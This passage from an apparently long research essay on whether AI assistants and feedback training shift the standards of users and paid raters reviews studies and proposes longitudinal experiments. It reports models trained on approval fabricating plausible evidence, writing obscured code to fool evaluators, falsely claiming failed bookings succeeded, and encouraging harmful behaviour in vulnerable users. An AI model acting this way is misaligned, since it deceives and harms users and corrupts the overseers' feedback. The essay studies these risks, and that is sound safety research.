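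Repeated use mattered more than personalisation. With each session, people felt closer to the assistant (by 0.15 points) and found it more competent and more useful (by 0.14 points each). These trends did not differ significantly between the groups. At first, personalisation made people less willing to take advice.

In the group whose assistant had no memory, people rated the assistant higher over time even though it had not changed, which is the pattern evaluator shaping would produce in ordinary ratings. But the rise could have other causes, since the topic changed every day and people may have learned to ask better questions. Ratings of how appropriate the replies were stayed flat, though a general loosening of standards should have raised them too. And because everyone talked to an AI, the study can't separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of answering the same questions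 five days in a row.

Participants in two of the groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those in the group with survey profiles did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant working from a file of personal data seems like a machine, and so is less of a substitute for human advisers. If so, a product feature could change an assistant's influence even when the underlying model stays the same.

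### Whether grades keep rising

Five days may be too short to show a trend in ratings. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults for four weeks of short weekday conversations. They adjusted the internal activity of one open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make it warmer or colder by varying degrees. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions, and this did not change over the month.

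So people became less impressed by warmth as they got used to it, which favours the small-and-checked view. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the kind of short-term preferences developers train on overestimate how much people will approve of warmth later. Yet sadness at the end of conversations rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. People could therefore rate an assistant lower over time and still become more reluctant to give it up. In the earlier accounting of total shaping, each reply would have less effect while the hours of use rose.

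The team also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same friendly, relationship-seeking behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, which is some evidence that propensity is growing with successive releases, at least for this behaviour. Researchers could use the dial to set one model to the warmth typical of 2023 and then to that of 2025, give each version to a random group of users, and measure how much this single change in newer assistants affects them.

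A smaller study comes closest to using anchor items. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 people to judge over a month whether news items were real or fake, sometimes with a chatbot's help and sometimes alone. Later sessions included two items that people had seen in the previous phase, but the team left these out of its analysis. It plans to release all 4,536 judgements, so others could check how the repeated ones changed. However, these are judgements of truth rather than grades for an assistant's replies, and they can change because someone has learned something.

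Rani and colleagues found that people judged better with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without it was 15.3% lower than at the start. If something similar happens to people who check an assistant's answers, they would become easier to deceive the longer they used it. The study had only 67 people, so it justifies looking for this effect but doesn't establish it.

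### How to read a null result from a large experiment

A study that follows assistant users for months might find no change, but that result would still be informative if it ruled out effects above a certain size, as experiments on social media have done. Around the 2020 US election, Meta let academic researchers alter the feeds of consenting users for three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for a random group of Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied more than 23,000 Facebook users and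 cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for a random group of them. They found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes and could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

This is strong evidence that a few months with a different feed don't transform people's politics. But on the scale used for Dana's grades, with a standard deviation of 20 points, 0.12 standard deviations is 2.4 points. An equally precise null result for an assistant would not rule out a 2-point shift in its evaluators' grades, which could matter to a developer choosing between versions with close scores.

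The participants had also used Facebook for years before anyone altered their feeds. Three months on a different feed did not undo whatever effects the old one had had, but those effects could still have been large. The participants' friends kept the usual feed, so any effect that requires a whole community's feeds to change could not appear. The control group's feed also changed, because Meta made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election (Bagchi and colleagues, 2024).

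Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds for ten days. This changed feelings towards the other party by about 2 points out of 100. The experiment was far smaller than the 2020 experiments, but it targeted one kind of content closely tied to the attitude it measured.

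In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. Researchers who only tested switching the algorithm off would have found no effect and might have concluded that it had no influence. The same could happen with assistants, so a panel has to observe people both as they start using a version and after they stop.

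### A year with an assistant

A panel could use an older and a newer version of one company's assistant, both kept unchanged for a year. Researchers would recruit people who use assistants little or not at all, because long-term users may already have changed. After six months, a randomly chosen half of the people on each version would switch to the other. This gives four groups: older version all year, newer version all year, older then newer, and newer then older.

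A fifth group would have only one short conversation a month, with half the group using each version. Few people would agree to avoid assistants for a year, so a low-use group is a practical substitute for a no-use group. Kirk and colleagues did something similar by having 1,506 other people hold a single conversation and surveying them again a month later.

Everyone would grade anchor pairs at the start, after one, three, six, nine and twelve months, and again after a period without the assistant. If, at twelve months, people who switched from the newer version to the older one still favour the newer version's style more than people who have used the older one all year, the newer version has had a lasting effect on their standards. If the two groups grade alike, its influence lasted only while they were using it.

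People who switch to a new version of an assistant may see the old one in it for a while. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, the users' perceptions of the chatbot converged on their perceptions of their own companions. The researchers should therefore wait a couple of months after the switch before they rely on the comparison, and they can use the groups that never switch as a check.

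The panel should also record what people do, since their own accounts can miss it. In the DeepMind study, people whose assistant remembered earlier conversations increased their disclosure of personal information faster than the others did, but they did not report disclosing more. The researchers could record how long people use the assistant, how often they check its claims elsewhere, which replies they rate, and which version they pick when both are free. With permission, they could also log how often people call or message their friends. In the sycophancy study, satisfaction was lower but people spent no less time together, and a year of records would show whether that time eventually declines too.

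### Taking the assistant away

At the end of the year, a random half of each full-use group would lose access for eight weeks while the other half kept it. If everyone lost access, researchers couldn't tell whether a return to earlier standards came from losing the assistant, the season, or boredom with the study.

There is a precedent for following assistant users over time, but not yet for using this method to test whether more capable systems shape their evaluators more. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* invites people to a four-phase study lasting about two weeks. Participants use chatbots normally, then face a block they can bypass, then one they can't, and finally return to normal use. The bypassable block would be worth copying, because counting how often people bypass it is a better measure of how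 much they want the assistant than a questionnaire.

Suppose that a year of use has shifted grades by 4 points, and that eight weeks without the assistant reduce the shift to 1 point. Three quarters of the effect has then reversed, which would be good news for Dana. But it wouldn't show that training avoids the effect, because developers collect ratings from people who are still using the assistant and whose standards have not yet recovered.

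### How many people to recruit

To detect a difference of d = 0.10 between two versions (2 points if the standard deviation is 20), researchers need about 1,570 people per version to finish the study. How many they must recruit depends on retention, which varies widely across existing studies.

| Study | Length | Share kept | Recruits for 1,570 finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28-day ChatGPT study | 4 weeks | 39% | 4,060 |
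| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 84% | 1,860 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 89% | 1,760 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 90% | 1,740 |

These shares are not all measured the same way. The 39% is 981 out of everyone who enrolled, so it reflects exclusions for low use as well as people who left. The 90% is measured from the end of the first session, so it leaves out people who never turned up. No study in the table lasted close to a year. If a panel lost 11% of its members every four weeks, as in the study by Kirk and colleagues, 22% would remain after a year, and getting 1,570 finishers would require about 7,100 recruits. Losses usually slow once the least committed have left, so the number needed might be lower.

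In the first six months, two of the four groups use the older version and two use the newer one, so 785 finishers per group give the main comparison the 1,570 per version it needs. At the end of the year, the researchers can regroup the same people by the version they used first, to look for lasting effects, or by the version they used last. With another 1,570 in the low-use group, the panel needs 4,710 finishers, or about 12,200 recruits if retention matches the 28-day study. Showing that a difference is smaller than 0.10 takes slightly more people than detecting a difference of that size, about 1,710 per version.

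That study would be large, though smaller than the feed experiments of 2020, and it would compare only two versions from one developer. To find out whether feedback training causes any difference between them, the researchers would have to add groups that use the matched copies without that training. They could limit the cost by testing those copies for three months first and continuing only if they saw a difference.

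### When people leave

Long studies can lose nearly everyone. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), which tested versions of a coaching chatbot, had 106 responses to its opening survey and 13 people who completed the study. The numbers matter less than who leaves. Here is an invented case in which the assistant moves half of its users 4 points towards flattery and irritates the other half, who move 4 points away from it. The average shift is zero. But if 90% of the first half stay and only 60% of the second, the average among those who stay is

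(0.9 × 4 − 0.6 × 4) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.8 points

and the study reports a shift that did not occur in the group as a whole.

The best protection against bias from dropout is to keep surveying people after they stop using the assistant, and to pay them for the surveys rather than for the use. The analysis should then count everyone in the group researchers assigned them to. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed their data this way, but the 28-day study excluded people who used ChatGPT too little. That exclusion is a serious loss when studying evaluator shaping, because people may use an assistant less when they are tired of being flattered.

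Departures also change the developer's data directly. Suppose that half of an assistant's users give flattering replies a 20-point lead over balanced ones and the other half give them no lead, for an average of 10. If 90% of the first half and 60% of the second still use the assistant a year later, the average lead among those who remain is 12. This isn't evaluator shaping, because no evaluator has changed, but a reward model trained on the new ratings would still favour flattery more. The panel can separate departures from shaping because it records how each person graded at the start.

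### Spillover and ethics

People in different groups may affect each other. If Dana has the newer version and her partner has the older one, they may read replies aloud to each other and end up with similar standards, which would hide a difference between the versions. Researchers can reduce this by assigning whole households or workplaces to one version, but people who live or work together resemble each other, so each adds less information. With 20 colleagues per workplace and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Assigning by household increases the sample much less, because households are smaller, and probably prevents most of the problem.

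People in a low-use group can also turn to a rival's assistant. If 40% of them did so and changed as much as full-time users, the measured effect would shrink to 60% of its true size, and the study would need 2.8 times as many people to detect it. Researchers should ask about other assistants in every survey wave and, with participants' consent, check the answers against records from their devices.

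Researchers must also decide whether it is ethical to give someone a flattering assistant for a year to see whether it changes them. If they use only versions the company has already released, participants get an assistant no worse than the public's, but they would still be using it more than they otherwise might, on the researchers' instructions. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants continuously, and the DeepMind team changed its instructions after a pilot in which the assistant made conversations more emotional. A year-long panel would need similar monitoring and rules set in advance for moving someone to another version or ending their participation.

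People who know that a study is about flattery will watch for it, so when asking for consent, the researchers could say only that the assistant may change and that the study concerns how opinions develop. They could explain the full purpose at the end and let people withdraw their data. The break may also upset some participants. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about conversations ending rose most in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Anyone who relies on the assistant in a crisis should be exempt from the break, and the others should be able to end it early.

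### Trajectories to look for

The table gives invented shifts in anchor grades for people who keep one version of the assistant all year and then lose access to it for eight weeks. Shifts are in points relative to the low-use group.

| | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification, older version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Amplification, newer version | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
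| Small-and-checked, older version | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Small-and-checked, newer version | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the amplification thesis is right, the newer version's lead should widen over the year and largely last through the break and a switch to the older version. In this example, the two versions look identical after one month, so a study as long as the existing ones would miss the difference. If the small-and-checked view is right, people should get used to each assistant, as they got used to warmth in the study by Kirk and colleagues, and their grades should return to where they began. The newer version may have a slightly larger effect for a while, but that difference should fade.

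Both versions might instead cause a lasting 3-point shift in grades over the year. That would show lasting evaluator shaping, but no sign that it grows from one version to the next. A developer would still have reason to worry, even though the amplification thesis had failed. The total shift might also stay the same because the newer version had less effect per hour but people used it for twice as long. To tell whether influence was weakening in that case, the researchers would need another group that used the newer version for a fixed number of hours.

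## Tracking paid raters: are they deceived, tired or changed?

Paid raters judge AI answers for hours at a time, and developers train on their verdicts, so a change in their standards would quickly affect the next model. Suppose Omar grades an assistant's answers full time, and his average mark rises from 62 out of 100 in March to 70 in June. The answers may have improved, or wrong answers may have become more convincing and deceive him more often. He may be tired or hurried and pass answers he would once have checked. Or his standards may have moved towards the assistant's way of answering. Only a change in his standards is evaluator shaping in the strict sense, and only if the assistant caused it.

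Omar's marks alone can't separate these causes, but each should leave different signs.

| Cause | His marks for fixed anchor answers | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Unchanged | Experts with unlimited time also prefer the June answers |
| Deception | Unchanged | He lowers his mark when he learns that an answer is wrong |
| Tiredness or hurry | Changed late in a shift, normal after a rest | More mistakes on questions with known answers |
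| Changed standards | Changed, even after a rest | He keeps the new marks when he has all the facts |

The causes can overlap. For example, a tired rater is easier to deceive, and a rater who trusts an assistant too much may stop checking its answers.

### Deceived raters

The best-known evidence on deception comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether training on human approval makes a model more often correct or only more convincing. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

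The team trained one model with 7 billion parameters for each task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, people had typically written two or three simple tests of their own. This substitute correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

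Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. Approval rose after reinforcement learning in all three settings, but correctness barely improved.

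| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In the first setting, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

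The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, such as statistics that seemed to support its answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied more on their own simple tests. In one case its program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem was clearly laid out and passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it typically failed the first test a student tried.

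Tiredness doesn't explain these errors well, because readers used their full three minutes on both versions and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Neither does a change of standards, because the same people judged both versions. The study therefore measured deception, and it provides little evidence about shaping. It also can't show whether deception grows with capability, because each task used only one size of model.

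For comparison, the team also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. These models became more accurate, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less. The reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, so people often said they were unsure. On programming questions, people's confidence better predicted whether the program worked. This suggests that the problem came from rewarding something that only resembled correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

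However, all of these figures are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward exploitation, which may explain much of the result. When they corrected the problems in one of the three settings, they found no evidence for the original claims. The critics, including Micah Carroll, who led the 2024 paper on influenceable reward functions, accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but dispute whether this experiment demonstrated it.

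If they are right, the evaluators may still have made the mistakes that Wen and colleagues recorded, since the bugs were in the training. But ordinary RLHF might not produce a model that misleads people so often. These figures are not a reliable basis for forecasting the effects of RLHF until someone has repeated the other two settings with corrected code.

Two later papers report results consistent with the original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and technically true statements that mislead. Ratings and misleading language rose together, but that doesn't establish that the language caused the higher ratings.

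*RLHS* (2025) gives more direct evidence about people. Participants rated a marketplace assistant and then learned the outcome. Their satisfaction with the version trained on immediate feedback then dropped sharply. This is what we would expect if they had been deceived, because people who lower their rating after learning the outcome are still applying a standard that the answer fails.

### Tired and strained raters

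Raters can become less accurate during a session even when the material they label has nothing to do with AI. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined records of 2,571 crowd workers who each sorted 200 small photographs into categories such as cat, ship and truck. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 workers were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session. Nine of those 18 had passed the checks meant to catch inattention.

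If every worker had kept to the average accuracy throughout, chance would have produced only one or two falls that large, so the drift is real. It affected only 0.7% of workers, but sorting photographs is easy and the sessions were short. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They also describe an analysis of 117,402 radiology reports in which junior doctors' drafts tended to differ more from the final versions as the day went on, with some recovery after lunch. This recovery suggests tiredness, since a lunch break should not restore someone's old standards.

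Longer-lasting strain would be harder to distinguish from shaping. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters who work for long periods with distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. It includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data from raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and much less is available about people who compare chatbot answers.

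The paper works through the arithmetic with illustrative figures. Suppose that raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The comforting answer's overall share then rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley–Terry model, its reward advantage is

ln(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

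Reinforcement learning can make this small advantage much larger. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds that the model gives the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds become about 3.3 times as high.

Hiring more people would not remove the 3-point shift, because the shift affects the average. It is also harder to measure when raters share conditions. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

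*Rater State Bias* makes several predictions that could distinguish strain in raters from a general taste for warmth. Raters' preference for validating answers should grow with the amount of distressing content they have seen. A model trained on their ratings should validate most on prompts about grief or loneliness, and hardly more than usual on neutral questions. The planned pilot would look for this pattern in responses to 200 prompts across three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B. Finding it would not prove that strained raters caused it, because developers might also make a model warmer on purpose.

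If Omar's strain comes from violent material and poor working conditions, the change in his marks isn't evaluator shaping, because the assistant didn't cause it. This holds even if the change lasts for months and benefits the assistant.

### Raters without settled standards

Anyone looking for a change in raters' standards assumes that those standards are otherwise stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position*. In one public dataset, they found a person who had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another, someone rated two near-identical requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0 for harmfulness. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

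These inconsistencies don't cancel out. Removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than the median also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the rest. Inattention may explain part of this, because random answers average 50 and so lower the average on any prompt that careful people rate above 50. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that it explains everything, since the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

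If raters became less consistent over several months, their average harm ratings could fall even though nobody had become more tolerant of harm. The drop would look like a shift in standards, so researchers should also measure how much each person's repeated ratings vary.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not help much. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then justified the choice. Four times per person, the next page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

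So if Omar defends his June marks, that is only weak evidence that he has a new standard, since he might defend almost any mark he believed was his. A better test is whether he gives the same marks when he later re-marks items he doesn't remember. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which secretly swapping people's choices affected what they chose afterwards. Weakly held preferences may therefore be easy to shape as well as hard to measure.

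### A study of drifting standards

A search found no published study that followed the same preference raters over months. The available evidence covers single sessions and occasional repeated ratings, so it can't show whether labelling one model's answers for weeks changes a person's standards.

To test this, researchers could hire people with no experience of rating AI answers and randomly assign them to three groups. For six weeks, one group would compare pairs of answers from an older model, another pairs from a new model, and the third pairs written by people. All three groups would have the same prompts, instructions, hours and pay.

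Everyone would grade the same anchor pairs before and after the six weeks, without knowing who wrote the answers. Each pair would contain two answers that experts with unlimited time had judged equally good, one in the new model's style and one in the older model's. Raters would grade the anchors after two days off, and some would grade more of them at the end of a long shift to measure tiredness. Both times, researchers would also hire new raters to grade the anchors once.

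The table gives invented figures for the new style's average lead over the old style, in points out of 100.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled the new model's answers | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Labelled the older model's answers | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Labelled human writing | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Fresh raters, different people each time | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The difference of differences between the two groups who labelled AI answers is

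(11 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 6 points

The 6-point difference shows that the choice of model affected the raters. It is the sum of the two models' effects, because they moved raters in opposite directions on this scale. Compared with the group that labelled human writing, the new model moved its raters 7 − 3 = 4 points towards its own style, and the older model moved its raters 3 − 1 = 2 points towards its own. The new model's effect is therefore 2 points larger, not 6.

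Tastes shifted by 2 points among the fresh raters, who had done no rating. The group that labelled human writing shifted by 3, so labelling itself seems to have added another point.

Fresh raters can also help to explain Omar's marks. Suppose that in June they give the March answers 62, as he did in March, and the June answers 67. The answers then account for 5 points of his 8-point rise. If experts with unlimited time rate the June answers only 2 points above the March ones, better quality accounts for 2 of those 5 points and deception for the other 3. If Omar's mark for the June answers drops from 70 to 69 after a holiday, tiredness accounts for 1 more point. The remaining 2 points are a lasting difference between him and a newcomer, and the randomised groups show how much of such a difference the assistant probably caused. Real effects may not add up so neatly, but the example shows that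 shaping might account for only a small part of a rise in ratings.

Each person should grade many anchor pairs because of the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found. Suppose that the true changes differ between people with a standard deviation of 6 points, and that random variation on a single pair has a standard deviation of 20 points. With 25 pairs per person, the random part falls to 4 points and the total standard deviation is √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.2. Detecting a 2-point difference between two groups then takes about 200 people in each group, compared with about 1,700 if each person grades only one pair.

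The researchers should randomly assign individual raters to models within each team. If whole teams labelled one model, differences between supervisors or working conditions could look like effects of the model. The researchers should also keep testing raters whom the contractor dismisses. If the contractor dismisses raters for disagreeing with the majority, and the majority's standards have shifted, the dismissed raters will be those who have changed least.

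### When models do the grading

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and the definition of an evaluator includes them. A grading model doesn't get tired, and its standards can't drift while its weights stay the same. If a developer uses the same frozen grader in March and June, any rise in the average score beyond random variation must come from changes in the answers, which may have improved or may just deceive the grader more often.

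A frozen grader can still change its verdict within a conversation. Wu had fifteen models choose between two responses and then told them, wrongly, that they had picked the other one. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Another condition explicitly pressured the models to change their choice, and the median model among the thirteen with clean data did so 91.4% of the time.

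None of the fifteen models was among the strongest of 2026, and an answer under evaluation doesn't usually include arguments against the grader's judgment. But it could include text that pressures the grader, and training might reward such text. The effect would end with the conversation, so it would be closer to deception than to shaping.

Shaping becomes possible when developers retrain or replace the grader. If Omar's standards have shifted and his labels train the next grader, it will learn the shifted standards. One model's preferences can also be passed on to another through training. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, and *Rater State Bias* suggests that these could have carried over a pattern from GPT-4o's own training, even though the original raters had no contact with Tulu. If an assistant's answers also help to train its grader, the grader may start to favour that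 assistant's style even if no person's standards have changed.

A single grader also applies the same bias to every label, so collecting more labels from it doesn't average the bias out. Graders from several companies would help, unless they learned from the same data.

Testing an AI grader for drift is much easier than testing Omar. Developers can keep every past version and run them all on the same anchor pairs, without earlier marks affecting later ones. To find the cause of a change, they could train one copy of a grader on labels for the older model's answers and another copy on labels for the new model's. Any consistent difference between the copies on the anchor pairs would come from the labels or the answers they were given for.

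More capable graders might also become harder to deceive at the same rate as assistants become better at deceiving. That would weaken the amplification thesis, which assumes that evaluators don't keep up. Researchers should therefore test new graders against new assistants, because pairing an old grader with a new assistant could make the problem look worse than it is.

### When raters use assistants

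Many raters may be submitting a chatbot's opinion as their own. Wen and colleagues removed evaluators who submitted answers in ChatGPT's style, and disabled copying so that the remaining students could not easily paste programs into a chatbot. A developer with thousands of remote contractors can't supervise them as closely.

Suppose that raters would choose the assistant's style in 50% of pairs on their own, but that they copy a chatbot's verdict for 30% of their labels. If the chatbot chooses its own style 80% of the time, the overall share becomes

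0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%

The labels have moved 9 points towards the chatbot's style, although nobody's taste has changed. To check this, raters could grade the anchors in a supervised room without a chatbot. If they return to 50%, the shift came from copying. If they stay nearer 59%, their own standards have probably changed too.

Raters may also use assistants at home, which could hide part of the new model's effect, as rival assistants could in a year-long panel. Researchers could let a random half of each group use an assistant at work to measure how much it changes both the labels and the raters themselves.

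### Which results would favour each view

As in the comparison of successive models, the amplification thesis predicts that newer feedback-trained models pull people's standards further towards their own style. The shift in raters' standards should persist after they rest, and retraining them on the grading instructions should become less effective at reversing it.

If the small-and-checked view is right, the pull will stay negligible or disappear after a few days off or a short retraining session. This view would also gain support if people who label one model's answers for weeks get bored with its style and mark it down.

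Newer models might instead deceive raters more often while anchor grades stay the same. That would support the claim that training on approval rewards influence, but not the claim that it changes evaluators. The remedies would also differ, because more time and better fact-checking tools can help a deceived rater but would do little for one who now prefers a worse kind of answer.

### What developers already know

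Outside researchers could run the six-week study with open models, but only developers can look back over several years of real ratings. Public datasets usually include the prompt, the answers and the label, and often the date, but they rarely identify raters reliably or record what else they had been working on. Developers and their contractors are likely to know who gave each rating, how long it took, which model version wrote the answers, when the instructions changed and which raters left. If they also repeat some test items to check quality, they may already have anchor grades covering months or years.

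Such records could answer part of the question without a new experiment. *Rater State Bias* recommends controlling for changes of model version when looking for drift. That makes sense for detecting strain, but it could remove the effect that a study of evaluator shaping is meant to measure. If different teams started labelling a new model at different times, a developer could instead compare the teams that had switched with those that had not.

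Reward models are routinely checked by how often they predict raters' choices correctly, but this check may not reveal a problem. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10% of training pairs, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of pairs were swapped for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Swaps did far more damage in the pairs that were closest to begin with. A slight change in raters' standards would reverse those close choices first, so it could do more harm than the same number of random mistakes.

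## Simulated users as a test bed

Simulated users are language models that play the part of a user or rater. They let researchers run experiments that would be unethical with real people, such as training an assistant to win approval from people in crisis and then watching what happens to them. Researchers can train an assistant on simulated ratings, repeat the training with a larger model, and trace how a flattering reply affects the reward used to train the next version.

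Simulation also lets researchers observe the same person both with and without the assistant, which no study of people can do. A real Dana spends the spring one way or the other, but researchers can copy a simulated Dana and give only one copy the assistant. The difference between the two copies' grades is the induced shift for that individual. A third copy can grade the anchor pairs, so that the grading doesn't affect how the others behave later. The results are only useful, though, if simulated people react to an assistant roughly as real people would.

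### Learning how preferences move

The 2022 recommender study that compared induced shifts with natural ones also proposed a way to build simulated users from ordinary records. A video service's records show which items it offered and which one a person chose, but not the preference behind the choice. Carroll and colleagues used a neural network to estimate that preference from the person's history, and a fixed rule to turn the estimate into a probability of choosing each item on the next list. They trained the network to make these probabilities fit the actual choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the software has the recommender offer a list, draws a choice using the predicted probabilities, adds both to the history and repeats.

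The team tested this on 10,000 simulated histories of ten choices each. The simulated people behaved according to an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The network estimated their true preferences almost as well as a method that was given the rules for how preferences changed.

The table uses two standards to measure how much the chosen items were worth to users under three recommenders. The difference between the two values for each recommender is the part of its apparent success that came from changing the users.

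| Recommender | By the preferences users developed with it | By their natural preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

Planning further ahead more than doubled the gap. If planning improves with capability, this supports the amplification thesis. The penalty removed most of the gap but also reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that a company might not accept. However, the team had designed the simulated users to choose more predictably in two regions of preference, so that a recommender would gain by steering them there. The experiment shows what a system can do when manipulation is rewarded, but not how often real services reward it.

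The results in the table are based on the simulated users' true preferences. When the team instead used the learned network to judge the long-term recommender, it estimated the value by natural preferences at 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. The network still correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. That is good enough for choosing between two recommenders, but a capability slope also depends on the sizes of the shifts.

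### Training an assistant on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chat assistant on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. In each round, the assistant held conversations and a second model predicted how the user would rate the replies. The team then trained the assistant to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. They repeated these rounds until the ratings stopped rising.

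Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, in four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence. The assistant learned to encourage them.
- In the booking setting, users wanted a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
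- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of the users went ahead.
- In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The assistant learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

Another copy of the Llama model supplied the ratings in three of the settings. Its ratings weren't realistic enough in the advice setting, so the team used GPT-4o-mini there. Nobody told the assistant to manipulate anyone, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

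At first, all the users rewarded harmful replies, which is implausible for therapy, so the team repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Some users' background information described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the rest were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still advising everyone else properly. This also happened when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible, so the assistant could identify them by other cues.

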